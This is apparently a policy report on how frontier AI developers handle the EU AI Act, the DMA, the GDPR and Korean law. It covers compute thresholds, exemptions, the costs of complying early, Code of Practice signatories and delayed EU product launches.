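- The large model writes a trillion tokens of training text. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 operations.
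- Halden trains a small model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including that text. This takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

The small model's total is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold, although it has learned from a model far above it. Recital 111 counts the generation of the training text, but doesn't mention the computing that produced the large model. (If Halden also sells the large model in the EU, that model still has all the systemic-risk duties. If Halden uses it only internally, its status is less clear.)

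Caputo raises a related objection about models that improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. The threshold doesn't count the computing power spent on answers unless regulators define "training" very broadly. He wrote in early 2025, when developers seemed to be getting less from ever larger training runs. Progress in training has since picked up again, but his objection still applies to models that get much of their ability from long reasoning.

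### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can close most of these gaps by designating a model. Under Article 51, it can decide that a model below the threshold has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power used;
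- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images and video;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

Halden's 9.6 × 10^24 model could meet several of these criteria if it performed like a frontier model and sold well. If the Commission designated it, Halden would have the same duties as for a model above the threshold. Halden could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission can also change the threshold.

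Staying below the threshold mostly changes who has to act. Above it, Halden must notify the Commission and argue that its model is not dangerous enough for the stricter class, whereas below it the Commission has to notice the model and argue that it is. This helps Halden because the office responsible has a few dozen safety staff, but it helps less as the model becomes better known. Caputo expects regulators to concentrate on a few leading companies, which would make it hard for OpenAI to go unnoticed and easier for a small laboratory.

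California has no equivalent power. SB 53 doesn't cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, however capable the model is. A distilled model could therefore escape California's law more reliably than the EU's. But SB 53's duties fall largely on the developer as a company, so a developer that also has a model above the threshold gains little from keeping another one below it.

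A company that modifies someone else's model can also try to keep the computation it adds below one-third of the original's training computation, the Commission's threshold for becoming the modified model's provider. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the company could add 9 × 10^24, almost enough to reach the systemic-risk threshold by itself, without becoming the provider. But the one-third threshold is only a rule of thumb, so staying below it doesn't guarantee that the company won't be treated as the provider.

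None of this is much use for Halden's main models. A frontier developer uses far more than 10^25 operations, and staying below that threshold would mean giving up the capability that customers pay for. Thresholds matter more for Halden's smaller models and for companies some way behind the frontier.

### Open-source release

A provider that releases its model as open source does not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an authorised representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, which are the duties most likely to cause disputes with rights holders.

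Yew and colleagues worried that developers could claim the exemption while sharing little, which they call "open-washing", because the Act didn't define a "free and open-source" licence. The Commission's guidelines, published a month after their paper, partly closed this gap by excluding licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so they don't qualify, even though anyone can download the weights.

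The guidelines do less to address models that are formally open but hard to use. A developer could publish a model that needs a rack of expensive chips to run, or leave out the safety filters that a business would want before deploying it. Yew and colleagues suggest that technical standards could specify what a developer must release.

The exemption for open models doesn't cover systemic-risk models, whose providers keep all their duties. An open release may even make those duties harder to meet, because the provider can't monitor how people use copies on their own machines. The exemption is therefore most valuable for a capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, like gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-V3, though such a model would lose it if designated as a systemic-risk model.

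### Research

Unlike the open-source exemption, the Act's exemption for scientific research doesn't exclude systemic-risk models, so in principle it could cover a model of any size.

Yew and colleagues point out that the text doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. They worry that a company could label product development as research, keep the findings secret and bring the results to market later. They also describe "data laundering", in which datasets collected for research end up in commercial products. The same team often does both research and product development, so an outsider would struggle to tell them apart.

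The research exemption is of limited use to a developer because it ends once a model has a second purpose. If Halden built a research model into its coding assistant and sold the assistant in Germany, it would need the documentation, the copyright policy and the safety assessment, and it would have to reconstruct records that it could have kept during training.

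## When does early compliance pay, and when does waiting?

Complying early with a new rule is often cheaper for a developer, because engineers can record how they train a model while they are training it. But legislators sometimes postpone a rule just before it applies, and a company that has already paid for audits and extra staff doesn't get its money back. In Europe, preparing early has mostly been the better choice for the duties on general-purpose models, but companies that waited to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems saved money.

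### The European timetable

The AI Act applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU moved some of the dates through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini gives the same new dates and confirms the unchanged ones.

| Date | What applies from then | Original date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models that reach the market from that day | Unchanged |
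| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers of general-purpose models; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by new systems | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
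| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

Stand-alone high-risk systems include software for choosing job applicants or assessing credit. The regulated products include toys and medical devices. A frontier developer has the main duties under these rules only if it offers a system for such a use, so the dates for general-purpose models and content marking matter more to it.

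### Korea's grace period

When South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the science ministry wanted an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Digital Today reports that during this period officials investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

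The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), according to a Chambers note on the draft decree. A company can be fined for not telling users that it uses AI, not appointing a required local representative, or ignoring a corrective order.

Many Korean companies still don't know exactly what the law requires. By late September, 212 of the 461 online questions to the ministry's help desk concerned the transparency duty (Jo, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*). The grace period ends in January 2027. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it because the detailed standards weren't settled (Kim, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*).

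### What the dates reward

Developers gained by releasing a model in the EU just before the August 2025 cut-off. A model released there on 1 August has two years to comply, while one released a day later had to comply at once. In its guidelines, the Commission adds to this advantage. It doesn't expect providers to retrain these older models, and it accepts gaps in the information on training data if filling them would be disproportionately hard, provided that the provider discloses and justifies them.

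The leading developers do not appear to have rushed to release models before the cut-off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, although launching a week earlier might have given them two more years to comply. One possible reason is that the cut-off is less strict than it looks. Under the guidelines, a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model if it builds on the same large pre-training run. Halden could therefore keep improving a model from July 2025 and argue that it has until August 2027 to comply. For a frontier model, that argument would probably lead to a dispute with the AI Office.

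Launching early brings a bigger benefit for high-risk systems, because their exemption has no general end date. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that a company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type without meeting them. It loses the exemption only if it significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company therefore gains by launching before December 2027 and then avoiding significant design changes. This suits a maker of credit-scoring software better than a developer that replaces the underlying model every few months.

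The grace period for content marking is short, and companies couldn't be sure of its length until last summer. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have given systems already on the market until 2 February 2027. The final law gave them until 2 December 2026, so a developer that had planned around the proposal lost two months.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties but the Commission couldn't fine them. This gave them a reason to start work in 2025 and a much stronger reason to finish by August 2026.

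### Early compliance as an investment

A developer facing a pending rule can pay now for compliance it may never need, or wait and risk paying more later. Economists would treat this choice as a problem of investment under uncertainty.

In an example with invented numbers, Halden can comply now for €10 million. There is a 40 percent chance that legislators will drop the rule. If they keep it, retrofitting will cost 1.5 times as much, or €15 million. The expected cost of waiting is 0.6 × €15 million = €9 million, so Halden should wait.

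Now suppose Halden would also lose €2 million to fines and missed sales if the rule stayed in force and Halden complied late. This adds 0.6 × €2 million = €1.2 million to the expected cost of waiting, bringing it to €10.2 million. Complying early would cost €200,000 less.

In general, complying early is cheaper when

*p* × (*k* × *C* + *L*) > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the rule stays, *C* is the cost of complying now, *k* is how many times more a retrofit costs, and *L* is the loss from fines and missed sales. With Halden's figures, *p* has to be above 10/17, or about 59 percent. At 60 percent, Halden is only just above the line. The table changes one number at a time.

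| Change | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | €10.2 million | Comply early, by €0.2 million |
| 50 percent chance that legislators drop the rule | €8.5 million | Wait, by €1.5 million |
| 10 percent chance that they drop it | €15.3 million | Comply early, by €5.3 million |
| A retrofit costs the same as complying now | €7.2 million | Wait, by €2.8 million |
| A retrofit costs three times as much | €19.2 million | Comply early, by €9.2 million |
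| Fines and lost sales come to €10 million | €15 million | Comply early, by €5 million |

**Early compliance is more likely to pay if the rule is likely to stay.** The best sign of a coming postponement is that the standards companies are supposed to follow don't exist a year before the deadline, which gives legislators a good reason to move it. A delay helps a company that waited even if the rule survives. If Halden could earn 10 percent a year on its money, paying the €17 million a year later would reduce the expected cost of waiting to about €9.3 million, making it cheaper than complying early.

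The cost of a retrofit depends on what the rule requires a company to change. If Halden has to remove a publisher's articles from a finished model, it may need to retrain it. A copyright policy costs about the same to write next year as now, and may cost less once other companies have published theirs.

Even a 1 percent chance of a €600 million fine under the EU's AI Act adds €6 million to the expected cost of waiting to comply. A frontier developer would hardly notice Korea's largest fine. Lost sales may matter more than fines in both the EU and Korea, since a bank can refuse to buy a model without the right documents long before a regulator acts.

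If Halden complies now and the EU later drops its rule, Halden would still need much of the work in California, where SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework similar to the document the EU's Code of Practice calls for. Complying early costs more if the EU keeps the rule but rewrites it. A 20 percent chance of having to redo €5 million of work adds €1 million to the expected cost of complying early, bringing it to €11 million, which is more than the cost of waiting.

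Halden can also split the work. Suppose €3 million of the €10 million pays for keeping records during training, which would cost €9 million to reconstruct afterwards. The other €7 million pays for tests under unfinished standards, and those tests would cost €6 million once the standards exist. The totals are still €10 million now or €15 million later. If Halden keeps the records now and postpones the tests, its expected cost is €3 million + 0.6 × (€6 million + €2 million) = €7.8 million, well below the expected cost of doing all the work now or none of it.

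The formula treats *p* as fixed, but companies can influence it. If all the large developers comply early, legislators have little reason to drop a rule. If most of an industry is unprepared a few months before the deadline, the government may decide that the deadline was unrealistic.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice let developers commit early. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission says a company can sign or withdraw at any time, so signing is much easier to reverse than most spending on compliance.

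Twenty-six companies were among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By April 2026 the list of signatories had 28 names, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The newest available version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from September 2026, has 21 names, again plus xAI. Eight little-known organisations, including Accexible and Lawise, were no longer listed, and one had been added. The list gives no reasons for the departures, and some of the eight may never have provided a general-purpose model.

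The large signatories OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were all still on the September list. Mistral had also joined dozens of European companies in a July 2025 letter asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. Preparing for the rules while lobbying for a delay was a sensible hedge.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (quoted on Mondaq). He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The European Commission says the Code adds no obligations and only helps providers meet existing ones. That is legally correct, since signing is voluntary. But the Code's measures are more specific than the Act's duties, so a signatory can end up promising something that a court might not have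 required.

Meta also had less to gain from signing than its competitors. It had released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, so it had until August 2027 to make them comply. A year later it accepted the separate EU code on marking AI-generated content (De Biase 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*), so its objection wasn't to European codes as such. More than 180 organisations had signed the content-marking code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

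xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said at the time that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Copyright may be where signing costs a developer most, because a promise about training data can matter in later disputes with rights holders.

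No Chinese developer is on the list, and we can only infer why DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba stayed out. A developer without European staff or assets has less to fear from a fine, so it gains less from a promise of easier supervision. The safety chapter also matters little for a model below the systemic-risk threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 appears to be.

The signatures are an imperfect test of whether early compliance is worthwhile. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, so signing required little extra work. A developer starting from nothing would have had more to do.

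### What signing brought

The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them comply rather than accuse them of breaking the Act. The law firm William Fry said in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this could create a two-tier system, in which signatories had a year's protection and other developers faced immediate legal risk. The difference was smaller than that suggests, because the Commission couldn't fine either group before August 2026.

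Signatories probably gained more from regular contact with the regulator. They set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the Code consistently. The AI Office also spent the year in "technical compliance dialogues" about how providers assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and has said they will continue. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative, but he doesn't say that only signatories benefited.

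The Commission warned that companies that do not sign the Code might receive more requests for information and access to their models. These companies also have to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. A developer that refuses to sign may therefore have to study the Code almost as closely as one that signs.

Signing the EU code of practice has limited legal force. A law firm's note on Mondaq said signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance, but the European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A lower fine is the more realistic benefit. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the Act requires the Commission to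 take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. He also reported an American complaint that the Commission was forcing US companies to sign.

Days before fines became possible, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The Commission still sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, in October 2026 about their models' break-ins. It hasn't named all the recipients, so outsiders can't yet tell whether Meta or the Chinese developers received more requests than the signatories.

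Early signatories also had to interpret a text that was still unclear. At the end of October 2026, almost three months after fines became possible, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one commitment. It covers how a provider should divide responsibility for systemic risk among the people who oversee the risk, own it, monitor it and check the controls. A company that reorganised its risk team in 2025 may now have to do so again.

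### Did the AI Omnibus penalise companies that prepared early?

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Parliament and the member states expected to agree in late April 2026 but missed that date because of a dispute over regulated products, according to a note on Mondaq. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, six days before the original deadline. A company that waited for certainty couldn't have met that deadline if the Omnibus had failed.

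Companies that prepared on time can fairly complain about the delay. Suppose a maker of recruitment software spent €10 million to be ready for August 2026. Spending the money 16 months earlier than necessary cost it about €1.4 million if it could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere. It will also have to pay for some of the work twice if the final standards differ from what it expected. A competitor that didn't prepare kept its money, and it can also launch a system before December 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the rules, as long as the design stays much the same.

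The Omnibus also relaxed a duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Companies now only have to take measures to support this knowledge, so those that had trained everyone thoroughly did more than the law now requires. The greater harm may be to future rules, since companies that have watched the EU move one deadline will think it more likely to move the next.

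The EU had good reasons, which companies could foresee, for delaying the high-risk rules. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance, though the deadline was August 2025 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Keeping the original date would have made careful companies comply without knowing what the standards required. The rules still exist, so most of the early work will eventually be useful. A company that can show its tests to a hospital or a bank may also win customers before 2027.

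The Omnibus seems to have put companies that prepared early for the high-risk rules at a modest disadvantage, mostly because they spent money sooner than they had to. The letter that Mistral joined had also asked the EU to pause the duties on general-purpose models, which apply to frontier developers, but the EU refused. Those duties began on schedule in 2025, as did the fines a year later. Anyone who had expected the EU to delay the whole Act would have been unprepared for these duties.

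### How companies timed their compliance with the GDPR

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. For *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019), Martin Degeling and colleagues monitored 6,579 popular websites across the EU. Nearly three-quarters of the sites that already had a privacy policy updated it close to the deadline, and changes slowed noticeably afterwards.

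Some companies later loosened their practices. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, counted the outside technology firms, such as advertising and analytics companies, that websites used on their pages. A week after the deadline, sites used 15 percent fewer of them for EU visitors. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, though it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The websites apparently responded more to the risk of enforcement than to the date the law applied.

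Early compliance had a clearer commercial purpose for companies that sold to other businesses. The GDPR requires a company to have a suitable contract with anyone who processes personal data on its behalf. Microsoft began offering its cloud customers contract terms that met this requirement in 2017, about a year before they needed them. It is hard to say how many sales this won, but after May 2018 businesses would have found it difficult to use a supplier without those terms. A frontier developer that sells its models to European banks is in a similar position.

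Surveys of readiness are much less reliable. In 2018 the consulting firm Capgemini found that 78 percent of companies expected to be ready for the GDPR by the deadline. In its 2019 survey, only 28 percent said they were compliant, and most of those said compliance had given them a competitive advantage. Executives were judging their own companies, and Capgemini sells help with compliance, so it benefits if readers think they are behind and would gain by catching up. The advantage may also come from good management, which could make companies both more profitable and quicker to comply. Surveys of readiness for the AI Act by software vendors and consultants have the same problems.

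Fines under the GDPR came slowly. In its first nine months, authorities imposed about €56 million in total, and €50 million of that was a single French fine against Google. Ireland's authority didn't fine a large American technology company in a cross-border case until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion. A company that put off compliance in 2018 therefore had years of low risk, followed by the possibility of a very large fine. A developer that is late in complying with the AI Act probably can't count on as long a delay, because the AI Office has far fewer companies to watch and sent its first formal requests about three weeks after it gained the power to fine.

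## How often do developers delay or withhold products instead of complying?

Between 2018 and 2026, four large American developers delayed or withheld about one in nine of their model releases in the EU, and about one in fourteen in the UK. Data protection law seems to have caused most of these delays, which had become rare by early 2026. But some new product features still don't reach Europe. In the summer of 2026, Apple and Google both offered AI assistants elsewhere that many or all Europeans couldn't use.

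### The count of 375 releases

The figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published in June 2026. Its researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

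| Releases delayed or withheld | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four developers | 11% | 7% |
| Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |

These shares amount to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI analyses 68 cases, so it apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both places. It attributes 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Its summary doesn't explain the other three. With 375 releases and two markets, developers had 750 opportunities to delay, and in about 7.5 percent of them they did so with regulation as the main apparent reason.

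Delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. GovAI ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found that the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. In 2024, the EU waited 71 days for the web app version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the top-ranked model, but European companies could use it through the API from the day it came out in America.

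Opus was late in the EU because Anthropic had not yet opened its web app there, although it had opened it in the UK in 2023. A single decision about a service can therefore add several late models to the count.

Delays became less common over time, and GovAI offers two explanations. The developers turned from research organisations into businesses, with compliance staff and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators also clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Developers should cope better with new laws too if the first explanation matters more, but if the second does, each new law could cause delays until regulators explain how it applies.

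GovAI found no delays in the EU or the UK among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy, including the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, may now limit European access more than regulation does.

### Why the EU waited more often than the UK

GovAI identifies data protection as the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers train on personal data. Regulation seems to have caused more trouble for models that handle images, audio or live video than for text-only models.

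GovAI thinks the two markets probably differ because EU regulators enforced the GDPR more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. The law's wording can't be the main reason, because Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after Brexit.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a launch. Halden's lawyers need six months to make sure a new voice feature complies with the GDPR. Launching at once would earn €12 million in the EU and €6 million in the UK over those months, and a fine in either place would cost €100 million. If Halden thinks the chance of a fine is 20 percent in the EU and 5 percent in the UK, the expected costs are €20 million and €5 million. Only the EU cost exceeds the earnings, so Halden waits there and launches in the UK.

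Laws that apply in the EU but not in the UK, such as the AI Act, could in principle explain part of the gap. But GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection, caused delays. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) accurately summarizes this finding for the years studied. The finding shouldn't be extended to later years, because the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, and fines for breaching them became possible only after it ended.

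OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which reached the EU in October 2024, is a possible exception. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the AI Act restricts emotion recognition in workplaces, and that it was unclear how this affected models that can recognise emotions from speech. OpenAI launched the feature in the EU before the restriction applied, so the Act can't have made a launch impossible.

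### What the count leaves out

GovAI calls its explanations tentative. A company's own statements are often the main public evidence of why it delayed a product. If a company exaggerated its legal risk to pressure regulators, an outside researcher could easily attribute the delay to regulation.

The study also covers only four companies, leaving out Apple, xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. Among the four, Meta delayed releases far more often than the average. The headline percentages count delayed and withheld releases together, so a model released a few weeks late counts as much as one that was never released.

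The count covers models more than the products built from them, which have sometimes launched much later. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Google's AI-written search summaries arrived after nine months, and in only eight member states.

GovAI's figures don't measure how much these delays harmed Europe. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the rules are stalling AI adoption, but release dates are weak evidence of how many people or businesses use a model. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told her that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design and implement AI rules. Policymakers would also need to know what Europeans gained from the wait, such as better privacy, which the study didn't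 set out to measure.

### Meta's Llama licences

Meta has withheld models from the EU through its licences. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it refused to license the image-processing versions to people living in the EU or companies based there. They could still use the smaller, text-only versions. The same exclusion applied to all the Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025, because they can all process images.

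Meta only partly excluded Europe from its release of Llama 4. People in the EU may still use products that contain the models, although Jackson writes that Meta released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe.

CEPA reports that Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to a July 2024 Axios report, the company was worried about training on European users' data under the GDPR, not about the AI Act. Meta planned to release the same model in the UK because it saw less uncertainty there, even though UK law was nearly identical to the GDPR. That fits GovAI's explanation of the gap between the two markets.

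The exclusion gives Meta limited legal protection. If Meta broke the GDPR by training on Europeans' data, refusing licences to European companies afterwards wouldn't undo the breach. The exclusion is also only partial, so it probably doesn't keep the models outside the AI Act. It may reduce Meta's exposure by limiting how many European companies build on the models.

Withholding the models also helped Meta's lobbying. In the month it released Llama 3.2, Meta drafted an open letter warning that Europeans could miss out on new technology unless the EU modernised its privacy rules. More than 50 companies signed it, including Ericsson and Spotify. Withholding the models gave Meta an example of the harm it warned about, and cost it little because it gave the models away.

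### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's case involves a competition law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular platforms. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS and iPadOS, the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. Article 6(7) requires Apple to give other companies the same access to those systems' features as its own services have.

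The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated infringements, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. Apple has annual sales of more than $400 billion, so 10 percent would exceed $40 billion. The Commission had already fined Apple €500 million under the DMA in April 2025 over its restrictions on app developers.

On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones or iPads when iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 came out. It gave no date for a later launch. Siri AI would also be unavailable on the Apple Watch in the EU, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. But people there would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

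This split makes it fairly clear that the DMA is the law involved. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to both Macs and iPhones in the EU. The main difference is the DMA's access duty, because the Commission has designated only iOS and iPadOS (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*).

Apple said the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to let any company's assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate safeguards. Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", software that would stand between those assistants and the device. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing this software over 18 months.

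The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

In both accounts, Apple wanted to launch Siri AI before giving competing assistants equal access, which Apple calls a gradual rollout and the Commission calls an exemption. Article 6(7) allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its operating system, so Apple could argue for permanent safeguards. But the article doesn't give Apple an 18-month head start, so the Commission has the better legal argument on timing. Whether the Trusted System Agent would eventually have been enough is a technical question that public statements can't settle.

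As the Commission says, the DMA does not prohibit new products, but Apple could lawfully launch Siri AI only after engineering work that Apple estimates would take up to 18 months.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke on 30 June to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, and a Commission spokesperson called the exchange constructive (Reuters, *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*). Cook and Virkkunen discussed how Apple could launch Siri AI without a DMA fine, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Tim Cook and EU tech chief hold virtual meeting over Siri AI* (Mendes, 2026). But in August the Commission was still publicly disputing Apple's account (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

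On 9 September, shortly before its release, iOS 27 was still due to come to European iPhones without Siri AI. MacRumors (2026) reports that Apple's 26 October update added new Siri AI languages, but this does not mean that Apple released the assistant in the EU.

The Siri AI case is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond to the AI Act. Neither company controls a phone's operating system, so neither has Apple's duty to share access to one. They could benefit from the DMA, because their assistants would gain access to the iPhone. The Commission has opened similar proceedings to specify how Google must give other companies' AI agents equal access to Android.

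### Gemini Spark

Google's Gemini Spark is an agent that can, with permission, use someone's Chrome browser, saved passwords and logged-in accounts to do errands on the web, such as starting to book a flight. A person must approve payments. Google extended it to more than 160 countries in July 2026. According to *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026), Google left out the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, and gave no reason.

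The list of excluded countries is only weak evidence of why Google withheld Spark. The DMA doesn't apply in Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria, so Google must have had some other reason for excluding them, which may have been convenience. All the excluded places have general data protection laws, and an agent that uses saved passwords raises privacy questions, but many of the countries that got Spark probably have such laws too. Competition law may still have mattered in the EU, since Google was only weeks away from having to let competing assistants match its own on Android.

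The table keeps the laws apart.

| Product | Missing from | Law at issue | Later outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bard, Google's first chatbot (2023) | EU | GDPR | Launched in July 2023 |
| Llama models that process images (2024 and 2025) | People and companies based in the EU | GDPR, according to Meta | Excluded from the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 licences |
| Apple Intelligence (2024) | iPhones and iPads in the EU | DMA, according to Apple | Launched on 31 March 2025 |
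| Siri AI (2026) | iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU | DMA, according to Apple | No launch date in September 2026 |
| Gemini Spark (2026) | EEA, Switzerland, UK and Nigeria | Google gave no reason | Still missing in September 2026 |

### The dispute over motives

Companies usually say they delay products because of legal risk, but CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect them of delaying to make a political point and undermine the rules. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that critics said much the same of Apple's announcement.

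In a September 2025 submission to the Commission, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the DMA, so it would benefit politically if disappointed customers blamed the EU. But a company that sincerely thought the law dangerous would also lobby against it and hold back products that might break it, so the lobbying doesn't prove that Apple invented the risk.

The European consumer organisation BEUC has a different objection. Its spokesman Sébastien Pant said that if companies can't guarantee that a product respects the law, consumers "are not missing out", because the product isn't yet safe to release. This argument is convincing when the law is clear and the company hasn't done the work to comply, but less so when a careful company can't find out what the law requires.

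Regnier compared the DMA to a speed limit. Markeviciute (2026) replies in *The EU's Digital Markets Act* that a speed limit is fixed, while the Commission judges gatekeepers' technical solutions case by case. She is right about the technical details, but the basic duty to give competitors equal access was clear well before Apple designed Siri AI.

Apple might also want to protect a commercial advantage. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Commission's view is that Apple wants to launch its own assistant before it allows effective competition. If so, Apple may understand the law and still prefer to wait, because Siri AI is worth less to it if competitors get the same access.

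Some products are late because they aren't ready. Apple postponed an earlier AI version of Siri worldwide in 2025. American customers sued, and under the settlement they will probably receive at least $61 for each eligible iPhone, according to MacRumors. This doesn't explain what happened with Siri AI in the EU, where Apple had a version for Macs but lacked the software to give other assistants access.

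### Evidence that would tell the motives apart

A company's internal documents from before the announcement would be the best evidence of why it delayed a product. Legal risk is the likely explanation if its lawyers warned of a fine while its engineers had a European version ready. If nobody had arranged computing capacity or support for European languages, the product wasn't ready. Emails in which lobbyists proposed the delay would suggest it was meant to pressure regulators. The Commission can demand information from gatekeepers and inspect their offices, so it could investigate Apple's reasons.

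A product's launch date also helps show whether a company delayed it because of legal risk or to put pressure on legislators. If legal risk caused the delay, the launch should follow a change to the product or an explanation from the regulator. For example, Google postponed Bard's EU launch after Ireland's data protection authority raised concerns, then released it there with more information and controls for users. If the company was applying pressure, it might launch after legislators relaxed the law, or once it became clear that they wouldn't.

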